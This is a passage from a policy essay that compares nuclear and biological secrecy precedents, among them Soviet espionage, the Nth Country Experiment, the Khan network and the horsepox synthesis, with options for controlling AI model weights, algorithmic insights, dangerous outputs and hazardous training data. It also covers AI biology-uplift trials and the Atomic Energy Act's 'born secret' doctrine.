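Ord estimates that key ideas reached the Soviet Union between roughly two months and two years after the British and Americans had them. He infers that an AI developer who plans to build a very powerful system first and make it safe afterwards may have almost no lead in which to do the safety work, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Ord acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they had unusual advantages. They could recruit from communist groups in Western universities, and many of their sources thought they were helping a wartime ally or the world. He still guesses that spying will remain highly effective.

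The German programme, which never learned of the withheld graphite result, is a better example for defenders of secrecy. But it also had far less money and political support than the American one.

Once the United States had bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, no security could hide the fact that an atomic bomb worked. Until then, any government considering a bomb programme risked spending a large part of its wealth on something that might prove impossible. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviets immediately expanded their programme. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told Congress that year that the world's scientists had learned more from this "big secret" than they could have from anything else.

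Three days after the Nagasaki bombing, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves wanted a clear line between what scientists could and couldn't discuss. The first printing contained a sentence about a problem that could shut down a reactor, and officials removed that sentence from the second. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

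### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much protection the remaining secrets provided. In May 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon for an imaginary "Nth country". Robert Selden joined them the next spring. None of them knew anything about weapon design. They could read anything unclassified, and their goal was a credible design with a "militarily significant yield".

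The laboratory gave the three physicists security clearances because any design they invented would be born secret. It also isolated them from the weapon designers who worked nearby. Dobson, Selden and Frank explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (1969) that all questions and answers had to be in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. When the physicists wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it on paper and the laboratory's experts sent back the result. The experts tried to answer only what the physicists had asked.

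The physicists chose to design the harder kind of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. They submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment formally ended in April 1967. They never built anything. The laboratory's specialists "tested" the design by assessing it and telling the physicists how it would have performed.

The 1969 report describes the experiment as successful, and Burr, drawing on interviews with the participants, says the device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that the evidence justified such confidence. Two Livermore reviewers calculated different figures than the designers did, and wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The comparison with Hiroshima came from one participant, who decades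 later recalled a remark that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude".

Wellerstein wrote this before the government released the 1969 report. The report's official verdict of success makes it less likely that the bomb would have failed completely, but censors removed most of the details, so the public still can't tell how well it would have worked.

The experiment left out the most expensive part of making a bomb, which is producing the nuclear material. The designers could assume they had plutonium, and they didn't have to manufacture any components. In the Manhattan Project, the plants that made bomb material at Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80% of the budget, while Los Alamos took 4%. Money is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since first-rate physicists were scarce but cost little to employ. Still, three people in their first years out of graduate school did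 much of the experiment's design work.

Unlike would-be bomb makers in 1945, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics, including material the government had declassified since the war. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy delayed anyone in the 1940s. It suggests that by the mid-1960s, keeping design information secret would have added at most a few person-years of work for a competent country.

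According to Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), however, the designers saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, although they admitted that further study might change their minds. In December 1966 they also predicted, from news reports, that China might test one within about a year, and it did so six months later.

### Centrifuge plans and the Khan network

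Since bomb design was not the main obstacle, a leak about how to produce bomb material could do more damage than one about design. This is why gas centrifuges worried the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s. Ord describes them as about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives, and says the innovations that made them practical were fairly minor.

The Soviets captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, at the end of World War II, and he helped them develop a successful centrifuge. They let him leave in 1956, but without his notes. He rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory.

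In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He had access to secret centrifuge documents and translated some of them. In December 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of companies that sold the parts, which were just as useful. Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Developing centrifuges by itself would probably have taken Pakistan considerably longer.

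Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to other governments. Iran bought plans and parts from it in 1987, but did not announce until April 2006 that it had enriched uranium, using 164 linked centrifuges. Libya bought designs, thousands of components and even plans for a bomb. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts, much of the equipment was still in boxes. North Korea got further, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. But it had tested two bombs by then, and its early weapons programme relied on plutonium.

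The same leaked technology produced very different results. It sped up Pakistan's program, which had trained engineers, money and a strong motive after India's 1974 explosion. Libya had money but lacked skilled people. Sanctions and politics also slowed some buyers, so poor engineering doesn't explain all of their delays. Even after the centrifuge plans had left the Netherlands, governments could still intercept parts, inspect factories and offer Libya reasons to stop.

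### Hydrogen bombs after *The Progressive*

Five countries had already built hydrogen bombs without Morland's article when Judge Warren stopped it in 1979. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, Britain took five, France eight, and China less than three. The Soviet Union took four, or six excluding its 1953 test, which got most of its energy from fission.

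Morland's article has been in print for 47 years. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, but a scientist who had helped run the tests later said it had not worked properly. North Korea claimed success in 2017, and the explosion was large enough for many foreign experts to believe it. The number of countries that have tested a working hydrogen bomb is therefore still five, or perhaps six or seven. There is no public evidence that India or North Korea learned anything important from the article.

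This is weak support for the injunction, since nothing in the record suggests that the article helped several medium-sized countries develop a hydrogen bomb faster, as Warren had feared. But that doesn't prove the article was harmless. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and other obstacles may have kept most countries from building a working atomic bomb.

### Withholding a toxin's sequence and publishing a virus

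Biology has fewer examples of this kind, and they are harder to interpret. In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by researchers in California about an apparently new botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the researchers believed no existing antitoxin would work against this one. They withheld the genetic sequence until somebody could develop a treatment.

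The sequence became public a little over a year later. Other scientists found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which removed the reason for secrecy. There is no sign that withholding the sequence stopped an attack, but secrecy probably made it harder for other laboratories to check the original claim and find that a treatment already existed.

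Researchers at the University of Alberta made the opposite choice with horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to harm people. Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans assembled the virus for about $100,000 from DNA pieces ordered from a company. They published the method in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018, after two other journals had rejected the paper. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics thought they had made it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

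Evans argued that earlier work on other viruses had already made clear that this was possible. But a proof can still matter when many people suspect the answer, as Groves said of the atomic bomb. The horsepox result had been in the news for six months before the paper appeared, so rejecting the manuscript could no longer have kept the experiment's success secret.

Nobody is known to have recreated smallpox since. That is reassuring but proves little, because eight years could easily pass without an attack even if the paper had doubled a small annual risk. The botulinum case has the same problem. Neither case is good evidence that secrecy delayed or prevented a weapon, or that openness helped anyone make one.

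### Skills that instructions leave out

Written information may do less damage than people fear because it leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* credits the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi with applying this distinction to nuclear weapons. They contrasted tacit knowledge with information that people can write down, copy and send to a stranger.

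For a 1995 article on whether humanity could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the history of weapons programmes and interviewed designers. Many physicists had expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing weapons and a generation of experts died, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft even if they had the old documents.

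British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union took four years after 1945 to test one, despite having detailed plans. Both delays fit the argument, but simpler explanations, including shortages of bomb material, could also account for them. The Nth Country Experiment counts against a strong version of the argument, since three people with no apprenticeship produced an apparently workable design. But Frank thought they had suffered from being unable to discuss their ideas with other specialists, and they never had to make any parts.

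Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms are variable and often respond badly to small changes in handling, so a written protocol that works in one laboratory may fail in another. The Soviet Union sent experienced specialists along with written procedures to set up anthrax production at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, but the plant still needed several years to succeed. Iraq produced thousands of litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War but put them in crude munitions that would probably have spread them poorly.

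The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and access to the published literature. It tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with either. It then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult was willing to commit mass murder, so lack of motive can't explain why its biological attacks failed.

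Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames bad management and the programmes' own secrecy. Scientists who can't consult outsiders, or even colleagues in the next building, take longer to find their mistakes. Outlawing biological weapons may therefore slow a programme by forcing it into secrecy, even if all the relevant papers are public.

One skilled person can still carry out a biological attack. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had spent decades working with anthrax. Ivins died before any trial, so no court examined the case against him. If the FBI was right, the need for tacit knowledge did not prevent the attack because Ivins already had that knowledge.

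### Can machines and better teaching replace skill?

The argument from tacit knowledge depends on how much skill the work still requires, and scientists can now buy products and services that replace some of that skill. The horsepox team could buy long pieces of DNA that earlier scientists would have had to assemble themselves. Kits and automated equipment have made many other procedures more reliable, and companies will do some of the work for a fee.

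Instruction is also getting better. Unlike a paper, an experienced colleague can answer a beginner's questions and suggest why an experiment failed. AI models can increasingly provide some of that help to anyone, at any hour. This is a serious objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning, because a tutor may be able to draw out and teach knowledge that nobody has written down.

The research organisation Active Site ran a trial in 2025 to test whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The 153 participants spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks modelled on that work, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial suggests that the AI models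 of summer 2025 did not make many beginners competent at this work. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and an expert who needs help with one unfamiliar step might benefit more than a beginner.

The tacit knowledge barrier is probably falling unevenly. Tasks that a company can automate are getting easier faster than those that require improvising with unfamiliar organisms and equipment. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including processing plants, specialists and institutions that can manage large construction projects. Better instruction won't supply those. A small biological attack requires much less, so a weaker tacit knowledge barrier matters more there.

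### What secrecy cost

Secrecy may also have endangered the people keeping the secrets. Quist reports that compartmentalisation allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge by keeping safety information from workers who needed it.

Secrecy also made it harder to forecast when the Soviets would build a bomb, and it left American leaders overconfident about how long their lead would last. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later Soviet bomb. Groves knew about the American hold on uranium, which most outside commentators did not. In 1945 he told senators that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Different agencies also held different pieces of the evidence and could not easily compare them.

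During the war, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw government science, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a big mistake, since the scientists had done much of the best thinking about what the weapons would mean. *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how these problems continued after the war. Officials debated in secret whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and security investigations damaged scientists' careers, most famously that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his clearance in 1954. The public had to take official claims about the weapons largely on trust.

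Secrecy may also have made it harder for countries to cooperate. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises research in which Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe count excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan failed, along with the developing Cold War and fears about national sovereignty. If secrecy contributed even slightly to the arms race, that harm could outweigh the benefit of slowing the spread of weapons by a year or two.

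### Delay, prevention or neither

The nuclear record suggests that secrecy can delay the spread of weapons. Tighter secrecy could probably have held back the Soviet bomb by a year or two, and Pakistan's by longer. But there is no clear case in which secrecy alone prevented a determined and capable country from getting the bomb. Controls on uranium, plutonium and equipment are more likely to have stopped some countries, and many others decided not to try.

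It is hard to show that secrecy even delayed the spread of biological weapons. Withholding the botulinum sequence delayed its publication, but there is no evidence that it delayed a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq failed or fell short despite a large open literature, and their lack of skill explains this better than any missing secret.

Successful secrecy is also hard to observe. Someone who looked for instructions, found none and gave up would leave no historical record, whereas the Fuchs and Khan cases are documented in thousands of pages. Judging secrecy by the known cases therefore probably underestimates how well it works against amateurs, who can't hire a spy or repeat the research. Amateurs matter much more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because they have almost no chance of producing plutonium.

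## Which precedent fits which part of an AI system?

A rule that suits one part of an AI system can be useless for another. Governments might try to control model weights, algorithmic insights, dangerous outputs, or hazardous training data. Dangerous outputs are answers that could help someone do serious harm, such as advice on growing a virus. Hazardous training data is information that makes a model trained on it more dangerous, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread.

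Six questions help match these parts with the precedents. Does misuse require something physical and scarce, as a bomb requires plutonium? Who creates the information? How many people have a legitimate use for it? Can anyone take it back after release? Can officials recognise in advance which information is dangerous? How bad is the worst plausible result?

| | Physical bottleneck | Who creates it | Legitimate uses | Recall after release | Dangerous part recognisable in advance | Worst plausible harm |
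|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons data | Strong: plutonium or enriched uranium | Mostly governments | Few for bomb designs, more for reactor data | No | Usually | Nuclear war |
| Dual-use biology | Moderate: laboratory, samples, DNA | Universities, companies, governments | Many | No | Sometimes | Pandemic |
| Encryption code | Almost none | Academics, companies, hobbyists | Very many | No | Yes, but the same code protects everyone | Lost intelligence, hidden plots |
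| Model weights | Strong for training, weak for copying | Mostly companies | Very many | No, once people download them | Only by testing, and incompletely | Pandemic or worse, depending on the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Weak, though large-scale use needs chips | Companies and universities | Very many | No | Rarely | Indirect, by helping others build dangerous models |
| Dangerous outputs | Depends on the task | The model, at a user's request | Few for weapon instructions, many for laboratory advice | No, but a company can refuse the next request | Often, for known dangers | Pandemic |
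| Hazardous training data | Moderate: new measurements need a laboratory | Mostly biologists | Some, including vaccines | No, unless it stays on a secure server | Fairly often | Pandemic, if a model puts it to use |

The cases differ less in the recall column than in how much work remains for the person who gets the information. The Dutch couldn't recall the centrifuge designs that Khan took to Pakistan, and no court could have made readers forget Morland's article.

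### Model weights

Stolen model weights are a finished product, unlike a stolen bomb design, which the thief still had to turn into a bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws this contrast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, comparing the theft of weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

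Physical controls therefore work better before training than after it. A government that limits the supply of advanced chips can affect who trains the next frontier model, but it can do much less about people who already have a trained model's weights. Hatz reports that even researchers who favour chip controls acknowledge this weakness, since the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

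Encryption is a better guide to how model weights spread, because encryption software and weights are both files that anyone can copy and that many people want for ordinary reasons. It is a poor guide to who can make weights, because any competent programmer could have written an encryption program like Snuffle, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. The export rules on encryption therefore withheld very little from foreigners, but a restriction on a frontier model's weights could keep them from most people until somebody else trains and releases a comparable model. The encryption precedent fits older or smaller models much better, because many developers can match them.

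Weights are also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The government could cut a few passages from an article about the hydrogen bomb and leave the rest readable, but a developer can't simply delete the numbers that hold a model's knowledge of viruses, because they also contribute to many other abilities.

### Guarding algorithmic insights like nuclear secrets

Algorithmic insights are closer to the information that the Atomic Energy Act covers, because they are knowledge of how to make something powerful. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that they needed protection years before weights did. A stolen copy of GPT-4, then a leading model, would soon be outdated, but American companies were already developing the methods for much stronger successors.

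Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. He guessed that American chip controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. A leak of one year's methods could therefore cancel the effect of the controls.

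That calculation depends on how soon rivals would find the same methods themselves. If they needed only six months, keeping a method secret would be worth a factor of about 1.8.

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks. He thought that perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough, few enough for a company to vet and monitor. He wanted the government to help companies resist the strongest spy agencies through measures such as security clearances, isolated data centres and the threat of prison for leaking. His best reason for government involvement is that a company that accepted a 10% slowdown for the sake of security might fall behind a careless competitor, even if the country would gain from all of them accepting it.

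His evidence that secrecy can work comes from trading firms, which keep their methods private even though an employee could reveal most of their advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging, but it overstates how easily AI companies could do the same. Trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, while California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to compete.

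Mark and Scher propose a broader scheme than Aschenbrenner, who mainly wants companies to guard what they already hold. Under their scheme, government agencies could classify sensitive AI research wherever it takes place, and researchers could publish it only after declassification. They would combine this with government approval for releasing models, since methods can spread even if no dangerous model does. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

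Mark and Scher point out that few states have nuclear weapons and that no group outside government is known to have them, but they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this. They also acknowledge that their own scheme would be hard to enforce. People can share AI research and start developing AI on a personal computer, so enforcement would depend heavily on the intelligence agencies.

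The gas centrifuge may be a better comparison for an algorithmic insight than the bomb is. A centrifuge makes bomb material cheaper, much as a better training method makes a capable model cheaper, and keeping its design secret proved worthwhile. But uranium centrifuges have few uses beyond reactors and bombs, while a training method that halves costs helps a hospital's supplier as much as a weapons laboratory. It is also hard to see what the AI equivalent of the "reasonable potential" test for new separation methods would be, since nearly all training methods are meant to make models more capable.

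### The case against the nuclear analogy

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly accept that AI could be very dangerous. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) even grant one important similarity: both technologies depend on physical inputs that few countries control. They say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

Klyman and Piliero's main objection is that nuclear technology has a usable line between peaceful and military uses, and AI does not. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so the United States can supply reactor fuel to partners who promise to do neither. But an AI system that helps chemists find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. No government has a near-monopoly on AI like the one Washington had on nuclear technology in 1946, either.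 Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that even the physical inputs to AI are comparable to nuclear ones. They argue that nuclear export controls work as a cartel, and a cartel needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Controls can still delay the technology's spread, but Horowitz and Kahn think governments should plan how to use the delay rather than expect to contain it.

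They also compare AI with physics doctorates. Both make it easier for a country to acquire terrible weapons, but governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, partly because Britain screens some foreign students before they can study sensitive subjects. A doctorate also takes years and trains one person, while a copied model can advise any number of people at once.

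They also argue that a single crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. That seems right for economic and military strength, apart from the possible breakthrough to superintelligence, which they treat as an exception. It is less convincing for misuse, because a model good enough to guide someone through making a dangerous virus will stay good enough when better models come out.

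In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear analogy useful for one purpose. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can be similarly alone in deciding to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks both arrangements give one person too much power. But the harm from a release comes later, through what many users choose to do with the model. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with those threats, which is hard to reconcile with the Manhattan Project-style race for advanced AI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

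These are strong objections to treating AI as a whole like a nuclear weapon, but weaker objections to keeping a small part of it secret. The fact that most uses of AI are harmless does not justify publishing instructions for a pandemic virus, and a company can protect its training methods without settling whether AI resembles uranium.

### Reviewing models like dangerous biology

Biology's rules have a more promising feature, a presumption that most research is innocent. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring companies to assess advanced systems in secure facilities before deployment. Scientists who might be building a system capable of a massive cyberattack would face standards like those for gain-of-function research. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis go further, proposing to adapt the DURC framework itself to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.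 They argue that regulators could redefine its criteria for such models, though they acknowledge its drawbacks in biology.

A DURC committee reviews a project before the experiment, when a scientist can usually say which virus is involved and how it might change. AI developers often can't predict which abilities a larger training run will produce. They have to train the model before they can test it, so any dangerous ability already exists when the review begins. This is closer to the position of the two journals in 2011 than to that of a committee reading a grant proposal, although the journals could have removed a methods section and AI developers have no equivalent section to remove.

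The biological rules also get most of their force from the threat of losing federal grants, which an AI company funded by investors doesn't have. Copying the policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) for AI would therefore produce a voluntary scheme for such companies, unless Congress required compliance by law.

Review fits dangerous outputs better than it fits weights, because a company that runs its own model can intervene in individual requests. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats, but no law required it to. If the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines, they could have kept the conversations private.

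Deciding what to block is harder. Few people have an innocent use for complete instructions for a weapon, but advice on why a cell culture keeps dying is useful to thousands of biologists and perhaps to one attacker. A series of harmless answers may also add up to a dangerous one, and a filter that checks each answer separately may miss this. Judge Warren worried about Morland assembling scattered facts into an article, and an AI model can do the same for people who lack his patience.

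AI can also produce knowledge that wasn't in any library. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to create novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence. A list of forbidden facts would not catch a design that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the list.

Publishing dangerous information can help defenders as well as attackers. In a 2020 paper on the offence-defence balance of scientific knowledge, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the information anyway, and partly on whether defenders can use it to protect against attacks adequately. In computer security, publishing a flaw often favours defenders because the software company can fix it and send the fix to users. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed the habit of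 disclosure from that field without checking whether the same conditions held.

The encryption precedent appeals to computer scientists partly because publishing a cipher lets experts find its weaknesses, and people can replace a broken one. Publishing the study of AI-designed proteins and DNA screening also went well, because software makers could update their systems before the paper appeared. A recipe for a virus is different, since a vaccine can take months to develop and much longer to reach everyone who needs it.

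### Do novices lack information or skill?

Blocking dangerous answers does little good if a would-be attacker would fail in the laboratory anyway. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used the Active Site trial to test whether AI improves novices' performance. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Most participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide how much the models could help.

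The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code. The other two were measuring tiny volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

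Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed that sequence, so the trial could not measure AI's effect on completion with any precision. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell as the weeks went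 on.

The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

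A reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND complicates the apparent lesson of these results, that AI can supply the information and the obstacle is a lack of practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and then a suitable way to join them, and they could do both entirely on a computer.

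The original trial recorded that 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials ordered the correct ones. But many had ordered several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of the 60 succeeded. Of the 48 who failed, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. The success rate for people with a workable plan was 41%, about twice what the original figures implied.

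Bad information may therefore have stopped more people at this task than poor lab skills did. Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench even with a correct plan, so the split is uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions less well. If they are right, a repeat of the trial today would probably find more uplift, though perhaps not a great deal, since more than half of those with a workable plan failed.

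In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 2025 trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The original trial's results probably rule out an uplift that large for the models it tested.

Users with some university biology may also be a greater concern than complete novices. The survey *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills,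 which makes inexperience a weak safeguard.

Evidence from working scientists points the other way. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a 2026 survey of researchers who used AI heavily but found it less helpful with lab experiments. Neither information nor skill is the only bottleneck, and better models should remove the shortage of correct information first. That strengthens the case for restricting the most dangerous outputs, at least for biology, but it does little to support restricting AI models in general, because any uplift would come from a narrow set of answers.

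### Hazardous training data

Biology's system of managed access already fits hazardous training data fairly well. Much of the dangerous information comes from experiments in which scientists change a pathogen and measure the result. Those experiments take time, need a suitable laboratory and often depend on public money, so a government has some influence over them before anyone trains a model on the results. The scientists also know which pathogen they have measured, while a developer looking for the dangerous part of a finished model has no comparable label to go by.

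Text that is already public is harder to control. A developer can leave it out of a model's training data, but each company makes that choice for itself. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text for several fairly small language models. The models resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with a question. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what its developer had removed.

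Experience with Evo 2 suggests that filtering works best for information that is hard to get elsewhere. The comparison with restricted data is closest for new measurements of pathogens, because they are specific, useful to relatively few people and expensive to reproduce. Born secrecy would still be a clumsy way to protect them, because a laboratory that finds a mutation making a virus resistant to drugs needs to tell hospitals quickly, including those abroad.

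### Can an analogy teach through its differences?

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even if it fits poorly. Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, grouped by subject, from the early years of a transformative technology to international strategy, global institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics usually respond to such work by listing differences between the two technologies, but Hatz considers it useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, the problems of inspecting software led several researchers to propose monitoring chips instead.

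The review can't show how often this succeeds, because Hatz included only works that engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. These criteria, which 43 works met, excluded any work whose author studied the comparison, found nothing useful in it and recommended nothing.

Comparing the separate parts of an AI system is a better test of the claim, and the results are mixed. Some differences were already clear. For example, anyone familiar with computers can see that inspectors can't count copies of a file as they count fuel rods, and nuclear history adds little to that.

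Precedents are more useful when they show why a policy worked or failed. Bomb designs leaked, but most people who might have wanted to use them still lacked plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who stole model weights would need only a modest number of chips to run them. Copying the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act would therefore not reproduce the nuclear record, even if American companies kept their secrets as well as Los Alamos did. Nor would controls on frontier weights necessarily fail as encryption export controls did, since those failed partly because foreigners could easily make their own encryption, which is much less true of frontier weights.

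Both lessons depend on knowing what caused the earlier outcome, and historians still disagree about how much secrecy did to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that there is only one nuclear history to learn from.

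## Could American law treat AI like nuclear data?

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but it may already cover some of what a chatbot writes. The Act's definition of "restricted data" includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that some of an AI model's answers, and perhaps its weights, could therefore be secret from the moment they exist. Even if they are right, the Act protects only nuclear information. Congress would have to pass a new law to restrict dangerous biology or AI research in the same way, and the courts would have to decide how much of that law the First Amendment allows.

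### When a chatbot describes a bomb

If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer may well count as communicating restricted data, according to Zhang and Henderson, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which Judge Warren accepted that a new combination of public facts could be secret. On their reading, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, could subpoena a developer to examine the model's outputs.

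The Act's text partly supports them, since it makes no exception for data that a machine produces. Goodale's old objection that printing an article isn't "communicating" it has less force here, because a company whose chatbot answers one person's question is communicating in the ordinary sense.

But Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability even for a synthesis of public facts. Warren's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he found that Morland's article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. An answer that only repeats declassified facts falls outside the definition.

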